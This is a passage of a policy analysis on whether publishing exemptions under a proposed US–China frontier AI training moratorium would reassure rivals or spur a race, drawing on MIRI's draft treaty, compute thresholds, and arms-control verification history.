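# Whether publishing AI training exemptions reassures rivals or accelerates races

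## What would be published and how rivals might react

A moratorium on frontier AI training is an agreed halt on training AI systems above a stated size or capability. Drafts of such agreements usually allow exemptions, which permit a named party to do a training run that the moratorium would otherwise forbid. Somebody would have to keep a record of the exemptions, and the signatories would have to decide whether to limit who may read it or make it a public register, open to anyone.

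Some people think a public register would reassure rivals, who could read each other's exemptions and would keep to the halt, while others think rivals would learn from the list, envy it or distrust it, and race harder. The question matters most for the United States and China. Their governments do not trust each other on AI, according to a speaker named Edelman in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

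### Training runs, FLOP and exemptions

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer's computers pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, shift the parameters slightly and repeat. A frontier run is close in size to the largest of its time. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, so developers and regulators measure a run by counting its arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

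Regulators like to measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed, because the hardware required is hard to hide. An H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4×10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a thousand of them about a month. An inspector can count chips and hours, even though nobody can say in advance how dangerous a model will be.

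The FLOP count has weaknesses as a measure for a register. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on compute does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms still improve models of the same size. The count also usually leaves out much of the compute a project uses. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses "training compute" for the final run alone, without the experiments that led up to it. GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably used more compute over its whole development, so a register of final runs would have ranked the two projects in the wrong order.

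Most concrete proposals still start from a compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and ends by proposing a treaty built on one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text so far, which would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

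A ceiling that low would block training runs nobody objects to, such as testing whether a safety method still works on a large model or training a large model to design medicines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of the same draft, grants that AI capabilities bring real benefits and that states do not want to fall behind their rivals. There is also a political reason for exemptions. Finke argues that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and an exemption is one way to leave them some.

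An exempted training run uses the same chips and staff as a forbidden one, and much the same methods. From outside, a data centre training a drug-design model looks like one training anything else. Any exemption could therefore be used to hide a forbidden run, which gives rivals some reason to want the details. A register entry might give the developer's name and the run's purpose, size in FLOP, location, and start and end dates. It might also describe the training method and the data, which would interest a competitor much more.

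All of this is hypothetical, because as of December 2026 no international moratorium on AI training is in force and no register of exemptions exists. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but their governments did agree to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, announced this and also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 30 November Britain was still calling for an international agreement, but none of the four guardrails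 set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) limits training.

### Reassurance and acceleration

Whether publishing exemptions reassures rivals or accelerates a race is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing a moratorium whose exemptions only officials can see with the same moratorium when its exemptions are published. A rival might resent the exemption itself, or relax because inspectors have visited the site, but neither reaction would show the effect of publication.

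The reassurance claim starts from the premise that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too (Wagman, 2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*). A government that knows its rival has exemptions but cannot see them must guess how many there are and how large, and cautious planners guess high. A short published list that gives the size and end date of each training run limits the guessing, so the government has less reason to hedge and keeps to the halt.

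If publishing exemptions reassures rivals, a government that reads its rival's list can be expected to lower or narrow its intelligence estimates of the rival's activity, shelve plans for a quick restart, and be more willing to accept a tighter ceiling at the next negotiation. Publication will reassure a government only if the list is shorter than it feared. A government that had assumed three exempted runs will not be reassured to read of thirty.

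Acceleration could come about in four ways, and each would leave different traces.

**The list shows what a developer is working towards.** If exemptions are scarce, a company that uses one on a particular kind of model shows its competitors that it thinks the idea is worth pursuing. Companies currently know little about each other's work. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wrote in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that AI companies "can only guess about what their peers have". If the list does influence rivals in this way, their hiring, projects and applications should shift towards the listed purposes after the entries appear. If all the companies shift at the same time, they probably had the same idea independently.

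**The list would show who is ahead.** The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that the size of most frontier runs is a trade secret. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. A published list would replace such estimates with stated figures, at least for exempted runs. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and thinks signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on that gap. Budgets and chip orders would probably change after publication, especially where the list corrected a rival's estimate of the gap, but it is not obvious in which direction. A state that discovers it is further behind than it thought may spend more or give up, and one that had overestimated its rival's lead may be reassured.

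**Publishing the list encourages matching claims.** A matching claim is a request for an exemption on the grounds that a rival has received one. This is the easiest route to check, because applicants must give their reasons in writing. But an applicant who would have asked anyway will also cite the precedent if it helps. The evidence is strong when a party applies for something it had shown no interest in before the rival's entry appeared, and total permitted training grows as a result.

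**The list might persuade a rival to start a covert run**, meaning a run above the limit that it hides from the other parties. The rival might decide that the published exemptions hide something larger, or that it will never catch up by legal means. The signs would be chips that nobody can account for, researchers who drop out of sight, a whistleblower, or, decades later, archived records in which officials give the list as their reason. Such a run would be hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that AI research looks harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, since data centres and chips are the only input with much of a physical footprint. A quiet year after publication would therefore be consistent both with the claim that publication reassures rivals and with a covert run that nobody has found.

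Publishing the list can also reassure rivals and accelerate a race at the same time. It may reassure a foreign ministry while companies in the same country copy what is on it.

### Who reads the record, and what it leaves out

A record of exemptions could have three audiences, which are often conflated in arguments about "transparency". Inspectors would see the most, including the site, the logs and perhaps the code. Rival governments might receive a summary if they agreed to keep it confidential. The third audience is everyone else, including competing companies, journalists, citizens and states that never signed.

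Much of the assurance people want from disclosure does not require making the information public. Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to report the size, methods, data and known capabilities of their models to governments in confidence, to protect trade secrets, and contrasted this with the public database in the then-draft EU AI Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on advance approval and data-centre audits, overseen by an international agency, for assurance that nobody is training in secret. This preference for confidentiality reflects the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also reveal what a rival could exploit.

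If the rival government already reads the confidential record, that government learns nothing new about the runs from its publication. The new readers are companies that might copy what it describes, states outside the agreement, and legislators at home who will ask why the other side got a permission and theirs did not. On this reasoning, full publication adds little reassurance between governments that already share records, and may greatly increase demands for matching permissions. It does benefit parties without access to the confidential record, and it gives more people a chance to notice errors.

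A register is accurate if every entry describes its run correctly, and complete if it includes every run above the limit. Verification means checking both, by inspection or by technical means, which publication alone does not do. Completeness is harder to check, as Scher's list of possible violators shows. Some are established companies, which inspectors know about and can visit. Others are secret state projects that inspectors may not suspect exist, and finding them means searching everywhere the register does not mention. Counting is difficult even when nobody is hiding. Epoch AI estimates that, at a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

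A suspicious government worries mainly about the training runs that are not on the register. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of suspicion in any scheme where states voluntarily hand over their chips for monitoring, with China assuming that the United States is holding some back and the United States assuming the same of China. Even a completely accurate register could leave that suspicion unchanged.

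### What other technologies can show

With no AI register to observe, the best evidence comes from places where states disclosed something they had reason to hide, or allowed an exception to a ban, and where the reactions of others left a paper trail. Four historical cases qualify:

- the missile forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, which the two sides first hid and later counted for each other. These bear on reassurance and on what happens when a rival learns who is ahead;
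- the biodefence programmes that states declare under the ban on biological weapons, where the permitted work can look very like the forbidden work;
- the exceptions to nuclear rules for India and for naval submarines, which bear on matching claims;
- the published exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that governments agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer. In form these come closest to a public register.

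The cases include both weapons and a chemical because, as Finke describes them, the risks of AI combine a possible catastrophe, as with nuclear and biological weapons, with economic benefits that a state gives up by holding back, as with environmental rules. No single case has both to the same degree.

Such cases can show that governments sometimes cite a rival's exemption when asking for their own, but not how often they would do so over AI. The sample is also skewed because historians can study only the covert programmes that came to light, so the record probably understates how often states responded to a disclosure by cheating.

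The weapons cases fit AI poorly in some respects. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Counts also become outdated faster. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so in two years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what takes nine times as much computation now. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

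The stakes were lower with methyl bromide than with AI, since no government feared that a neighbour with more pesticide would come to dominate it. If states stayed calm about each other's published exemptions, that would be weak evidence of how they would behave over a technology they think might decide a war. Evidence that they copied each other's requests would be more informative, because they would have stronger reasons to do so over AI.

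## A draft US–China treaty and who would see its exempted runs

The wording of the moratorium would determine who could read a record of exemptions. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty on 18 November 2025. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

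Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, would set policy and appoint a director-general. The director-general's staff would form the Coalition Technical Body, which would receive declarations, coordinate inspections and keep the records. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions.

### The limits and the exemptions

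Article IV sorts training runs by size. Developers may train with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP they need permission, and the technical body may monitor the run. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP the agreement bans training. For post-training, the further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This lower limit is aimed at older models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can ban the large runs that would make them much better.

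The ban would have caught even models just short of the frontier. MIRI's post explaining the numbers estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5×10<sup>24</sup>. A commenter under the post notes that the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> for "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> for a "frontier" model under California's SB 53. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. It also accounted for improvements in algorithms during the year or two before an agreement could take effect.

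A low ceiling means many potential applicants for exemptions. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit costs around a million dollars, which many universities and start-ups could afford. At the same price per operation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $100 million, so a register of exemptions from a ceiling that high would list few names.

The draft calls its exemptions "carveouts". The technical body may grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the director-general judges safe. Some would let a developer exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under the technical body's oversight. Others would only give runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a presumption of approval. Article IV contains no application procedure, no time limit on exemptions and no duty to explain a refusal, although negotiators could add these in an annex.

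Before starting a run that the technical body has exempted, a developer would still have to report it, hand over its code and an estimate of its size, and allow supervised access to its data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. According to MIRI's summary, this applies to every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would include the exempted runs above the ceiling. The presumption of approval covers only the technical body, so an inspector could still refuse.

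China could block an American company's cancer model either by vetoing the exemption on the Executive Council or through its inspector at the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese company. Because each government must be told about an exemption to be able to veto it, both would know about every exemption before the run began.

A training run that began as a violation could also end up with permission. If a government discovers a run above the limit in its own territory, it must report and halt the run, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. Officials in Washington and Beijing would know this history, but a reader of a public register might see only an ordinary exemption unless the entry said how it came about.

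### What Washington and Beijing would see

Under Article IV, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China. Article X goes further and requires it to give both governments everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers. Scher and colleagues wrote the rule this way because they believe each government will insist on checking compliance with its own analysts.

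The rule is in tension with another part of Article X, which is meant to protect the identity of whistleblowers. If a Chinese engineer reported a covert run to the technical body, the rule, read literally, would require the staff to pass the report to Beijing. Negotiators would have to decide which clause takes precedence.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, handled information very differently. It was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under its *Article IV*, an international agency would keep what it knows about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would tell every party to the treaty. The agency would sit under a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. An exemption would need two-thirds of the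 council, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. If the agency did not respond to a declared run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead.

The effect of publishing the exemptions would depend on the version of the treaty. Under the earlier one, Chinese officials might know that an American company had an exemption, because China would vote on it, but they would not see the agency's file on the run. They would learn something new from a detailed public register, which could calm or alarm them. Under the November 2025 text, they would already have read the file and sent an inspector to the site. Anyone who argues that a public register would reassure Beijing therefore has to specify which version they are assuming.

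The two governments would still not see everything, because the technical body can only pass on what it has found out. If American satellites spotted a large undeclared building in China with its own substation, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and China, as a member, could block it. (The earlier version needed only a majority.) The United States would then have its own intelligence, whatever whistleblowers had told it, and complete files on the runs that China had chosen to declare. A public register would not help, because it would contain the same declared runs.

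### Whether anything would be public

No clause in the draft provides for publishing the exemptions or any other declared run. The register in Article V lists chips. Each government would send the technical body the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, and update the list at least every 90 days. The technical body would then pass the list to Washington and Beijing.

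Two clauses could make some information public. Article XIII allows the technical body to test models trained under the agreement. MIRI describes the details of these tests as secret by default, and the director-general may release them only if that seems necessary to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction. Article XII permits states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a data centre that is being used to build superintelligence. A state that does so must publicly identify the activities and equipment it attacked, which could reveal a forbidden run. The public would still have no right to learn about permitted runs.

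The authors cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as evidence that confidentiality and public reporting can coexist. Its staff must not disclose industrial secrets, but it regularly publishes detailed reports on nuclear developments. A technical body could likewise publish yearly totals, such as the number of exemptions and their purposes, without describing individual runs, though the draft does not require it to.

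The steps MIRI imagines on the way to a full agreement are also mostly confidential. Early on, the two countries would make limited disclosures, some public, to draw attention to emerging risks. Later they would notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems. The incident channel of September 2026 is a small step in this direction, but it does not cover training runs.

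### The leaks the authors accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this much inspection could expose information a government or company wants to hide. Monitoring a chip might reveal military secrets or users' private data, and a government that shares a satellite image or an agent's report puts its sources at some risk. To limit these risks, the draft bars inspectors from carrying storage devices out of a training site and may require staff to read sensitive data on the premises. Intelligence agencies could also negotiate lighter physical access to their own data centres, with automated monitoring instead. Scher and colleagues worry that this concession might look unfair to everyone else.

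They accept the remaining risk that secrets will leak because they think having no inspection would be worse. Without inspection, each government might cheat because it believed the other was about to. They think a single hidden project that built superintelligence could kill everyone, so they would rather lose some secrets and have a better chance of finding such a project.

Other work on verification looks for ways to inspect AI development while exposing fewer secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from ordinary ones and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less by accident. It also raises the possibility of zero-knowledge review, in which an AI system would examine secret code or data and report only whether it complied with the rules. Both sides would have to trust that system, and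 the proposal depends on further progress in AI capabilities and safety.

This reasoning justifies showing secrets to the government that needs the assurance, but it does not obviously justify publishing them. If the technical body published an American company's training code after a Chinese inspector had read it, more people would learn the secret, but China would be no more confident.

### One invented entry

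How much a register would reveal depends on which fields it includes, and numbers that look harmless separately can reveal more when combined. Suppose the technical body exempts a company that wants to train a model for designing medicines, and publishes the run's size, 5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and its chip count, 10,000 H100-equivalents. The run is about as large as the one that produced gpt-oss-120B and would cost around $5 million at MIRI's price.

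Size, chips and time are tied together by simple arithmetic:

size of run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s together perform about 3.96×10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At that rate, 5×10<sup>24</sup> operations take 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days.

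A reader who knows the run's size and the chip count can work out roughly how long it takes. If the company published the duration instead of the chip count, the reader could work out the chip count. Either estimate depends on a guess about utilisation. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the run takes between about 12 and 20 days, which is still precise enough for a competitor planning its own launch.

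Competitors could use the three published numbers to calculate a fourth, the run's chip utilisation. If the register listed the same run as taking 10 days, the company would have needed 58% utilisation at 16-bit precision, which would be impressive engineering. A competitor might suspect instead that the company had used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed and would need only 29%. Either way, the competitor would learn something about the company's methods that the register was not meant to disclose. Arms control verification data can also allow unintended inferences of this kind.

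A series of entries would reveal more than a single one. Here are three invented ones from the same company over about 14 months. The last two columns are not in the register, but anyone could calculate them from the entries.

| Entry | Size (FLOP) | Chips | Duration | Implied utilisation | Time the same chips would need for a run as large as Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5×10<sup>24</sup> | 10,000 | 14.6 days | 40% | 4 years |
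| August | 5×10<sup>24</sup> | 10,000 | 11.7 days | 50% | 3.2 years |
| March | 2×10<sup>25</sup> | 25,000 | 18.7 days | 50% | 1.3 years |

Between January and August the company bought no chips for these runs but got a quarter more work out of the ones it had. By the following March it had two and a half times as many chips. The last column, which matters most to a nervous reader, shows how long the company would need to break out of the agreement by using its permitted hardware for a forbidden run as large as Grok 4's, about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That time falls by about two-thirds in 14 months, even though every entry is accurate and every run is legal.

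The estimate is crude because it assumes that the company used all its chips for the listed run, when it may own many more, and that a frontier language model would run as efficiently as a model of molecules. But rivals plan on crude estimates when they have nothing better. If the company later sold the three models, competitors could compare each one's performance with its listed size and see how much the company's data and algorithms had improved. The technical body is supposed to make a similar comparison for the runs it monitors, to judge whether the limits are still low enough.

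Coarser public entries would reveal less. If the January entry gave a duration of 14.6 days, no chip count, and only a size band of 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a reader who assumed 40% utilisation could infer only that the company had used between 2,000 and 20,000 chips. The technical body could also wait until a run had finished before publishing its entry. The US and Chinese governments would still have the exact figures in either case, so a less detailed public version would not reduce their assurance.

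### Who would learn something new

With both governments already holding the files, publication would mainly inform companies, other countries and the public.

Companies would learn what their competitors were working on and roughly what it cost. They would learn less about methods, because the draft limits runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to whitelisted techniques and restricts research into better ones, so an entry should not reveal a new algorithm. A competitor could still time its own product to the listed end date, or make a matching claim.

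Each country's inspector can veto an exemption, which complicates requests to match one already granted. Suppose a Chinese company asks for the same exemption as the American medicine company. If the American inspector refuses, the Chinese inspector can refuse the next American application. The two governments might block each other until hardly anyone got an exemption, or they might trade approvals, so that exempted training grew on both sides. Either could happen without a public register, since both governments would know about earlier decisions. Publication would also let companies point to a competitor's entry and complain to their own government that they were losing a market. That pressure seems more likely to lead the governments to trade approvals than to block them, and it could come from many companies, since many could afford a run at a few million dollars.

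Some companies might get the information anyway. Article X obliges the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but it does not specify what a government may tell its own companies after receiving the files. A ministry could quietly brief a favoured laboratory about a foreign competitor's run. If that is likely, the choice is partly between a few well-connected companies knowing about the run and all of them knowing, which weakens the case against publication.

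Other countries have more to gain from a public register than the United States and China do. A country could sign the agreement, give up large training runs and move its chips into monitored buildings without any right to see what the two leading powers had exempted. The Executive Council may invite other countries to its discussions and show them sensitive material, but it chooses which ones. A public register would let the rest check whether the United States and China were keeping to the spirit of the halt. A short list of modest medical runs might persuade a hesitant government to join, but if the list were long and mostly American and Chinese, that government could reasonably ask for its own exemptions or stay out.

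Staying out would put a government at a disadvantage, because the draft would cut non-members off from AI chips. Non-member governments, and criminals, might use the register to help them steal an exempted model. An exempted model above the ceiling could be among the most capable that anyone had legally trained since the halt began. If its entry gave a location and an end date, a thief would know where to find it and when it would be ready. There is little reason to publish a run's location before the run ends, and perhaps little reason afterwards.

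The public includes legislators who would have to ratify the agreement and keep funding it, many of whom would not see the confidential files. An American senator who suspects that China has won dozens of exemptions might be reassured by a published list showing four, even though American intelligence officers already knew the number. This effect on domestic politics may be the best remaining argument that publication reassures, but publication could as easily backfire, since the same senator might read the list and demand a fifth exemption for the United States.

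The public also includes people who work in data centres. A manager may tell an engineer on a very large training run that the company has an exemption, which the engineer cannot check if the register is confidential. If the register were public, a missing entry would be a good reason to contact the technical body, and the draft relies heavily on such reports to find covert runs. A confidential hotline that confirmed whether a given run had permission would provide much of the same benefit without revealing anything to competitors, though an engineer who feared being identified might prefer to look at a web page.

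Outsiders could also help from further away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that news reports and social media posts could reveal the construction of hidden data centres, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspected sites. A register of exemptions would be of limited use for this because most data centres would never appear on it. The agreement lets companies keep running existing models, so a large unlisted data centre could be legal. To tell a hidden data centre from a permitted one, outsiders would need the register of chips, with its addresses and serial numbers, which governments would be far more reluctant to publish.

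## Why disclosure in arms control can both reassure and expose

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, since a state can let the other side inspect its compliance. But what inspectors see may also help their government win a war. A state must therefore reveal enough to dispel suspicion without becoming vulnerable, and sometimes no level of openness does both. A public register of AI training exemptions raises the same transparency–security trade-off, with a larger audience than arms inspections have.

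### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and another, the monitoring state, wants to prevent it. In each period, the monitoring state either offers a division of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as invading, imposing sanctions or arming in return. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and may then invest secretly in weapons.

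Without a deal, the arming state invests, because new weapons would win it better offers. The monitoring state then fights, arms or puts up with it. All of these waste resources that a deal would save, and the monitoring state can use the saving to reward compliance. It withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

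Here λ is the chance that one period's secret investment produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an investment that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapons rather than getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose and the right side is what it can expect to gain. (A successful cheat loses the reward too, since it has every reason to show off its new weapons.)

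Suppose, for illustration, that the disputed goods are worth 100, and a conflict would leave the monitoring state with 65 and the arming state with 20. A deal saves the 15 that conflict would destroy. New weapons would raise the arming state's share from 20 to 60, and each attempt to get them costs 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the monitoring state must notice about 11% of unfinished attempts in each period, and if the chance is 30%, it must notice about 62%.

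Inspections can also reveal too much for the deal to survive. The arming state can always expel the monitors and start building weapons, which in the 10% case is worth 23 to it (a 10% chance of 60 and a 90% chance of 20, minus 1 for building the weapons). The deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves at most 77 for the monitoring state. If inspections reveal so many weaknesses that the monitoring state expects more than 77 from a conflict, it will break the deal and exploit them. It expected 65 before the inspections, so what it learns can raise that by at most 12, or by only 4 in the 30% case.

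When states can arm quickly, arms control requires more monitoring and can tolerate fewer leaks. AI training probably resembles this case, since a company with an exemption already has everything it needs to carry out a forbidden run.

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if the monitoring is imperfect. Deals in the model therefore fail because monitoring also reveals other information. A public register would help a deal if it raised τ, the chance of catching a covert run, and harm it if it improved the rival's prospects in a race. Entries for permitted runs raise τ only a little, by letting analysts set aside the activity those runs explain and concentrate on the rest.

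### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The same office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes and for his personal security. The United States was encouraging coups against him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

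Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence about Saddam's motives is strong, but the claim about the war is less certain, because he planned to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended and Washington was trying to overthrow him anyway. Perfect inspections would have settled whether he had weapons, but they might not have enabled the two governments to coexist.

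Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit their battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The same powers could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because a factory making commercial aircraft could soon switch to bombers. Inspections could have dealt with that, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and the Admiralty wanted to keep this secret.

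Britain feared disclosure partly because its ally France would see it. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and would have doubted it after seeing how small Britain's stocks were. A register read only by the rival government avoids this kind of damage, unlike a public one.

The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* documents the Cold War cases. In 1951 the CIA was weighing what each superpower would incidentally learn from inspecting the other. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to gain more from a general look around, because Soviet society was so closed. In 1964 the two sides discussed freezing their missile numbers, but the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 they signed SALT I, which relied on satellites instead of inspections.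 By then satellites could reliably count silos but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because the missiles' mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials then realised that the Soviets would have the same right. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory.

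The two sides eventually agreed to narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that checked the second stage's dimensions, so inspectors could rule out an SS-20 without opening the canister. Soviet leaders had also decided by then that inspections would mostly embarrass their generals. The scanner still drew complaints later that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

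Like the scanner, a device or inspector could confirm that an exempted AI training run had stayed within its limits and report nothing else. An entry that gives the run's size, chips and dates reveals far more.

In principle, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would remove the trade-off between reassurance and exposure. This works only if both sides trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason not to. The November 2025 draft treaty on AI lacks this protection because its technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.

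Coe and Vaynman point out that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but their share of spending is not evidence of how often the trade-off prevented a deal. In 1964, for instance, a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind in missile numbers, which was reason enough to refuse it.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, also question how much the satellites explain. American intelligence had located the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and the same pads. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, so analysts could tell them apart from space rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors would not be enough for AI, because forbidden training would also have to look different from permitted training.

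### Telling forbidden training from permitted training

Vaynman and Volpe rate 24 weapon technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection also reveals more about other military and economic activities when the technology is widely used.

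| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements often need intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

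Intrusive inspections can be tolerable for nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also recognised that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

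Satellites were not isolated in this way. By the 1980s, armies and businesses both depended on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration called a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons impossible to verify and said that the disclosures involved could create an unacceptable risk. Biotechnology is in the same corner of the table, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspection system.

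Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will end up there too. AI was not one of their cases, though, and their rules exclude technologies that only support or improve other weapons, as much military AI does. Their forecast also concerns controls on military applications, where an inspector would have to look inside a system to learn its purpose.

A cap on training runs requires inspectors to learn less, because it forbids every run above a certain size. They can look for chips and electricity without working out whether a model will fly drones or sort post. Coe and Vaynman mention a comparable option for the 1920s, a ban on making all motor vehicles. Compliance would have been easy to check, but states would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries as well. A moratorium on large training runs would similarly sacrifice civilian uses to make verification easier.

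Exemptions undo part of that sacrifice, but they also bring back the problem of telling uses apart. If a company may exceed the cap to design medicines, somebody has to check that it is designing medicines. Checking requires access to data and code, which are far more sensitive than an electricity bill. A register can list the approved purpose, but readers can't tell from the entry whether the company kept to it.

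AI training is also highly integrated at present. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector measuring a single run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Governments could reduce this exposure by putting large training runs in separate buildings, as they did with missiles and space rockets, but today's data centres were not planned that way.

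### When a declaration is worth believing

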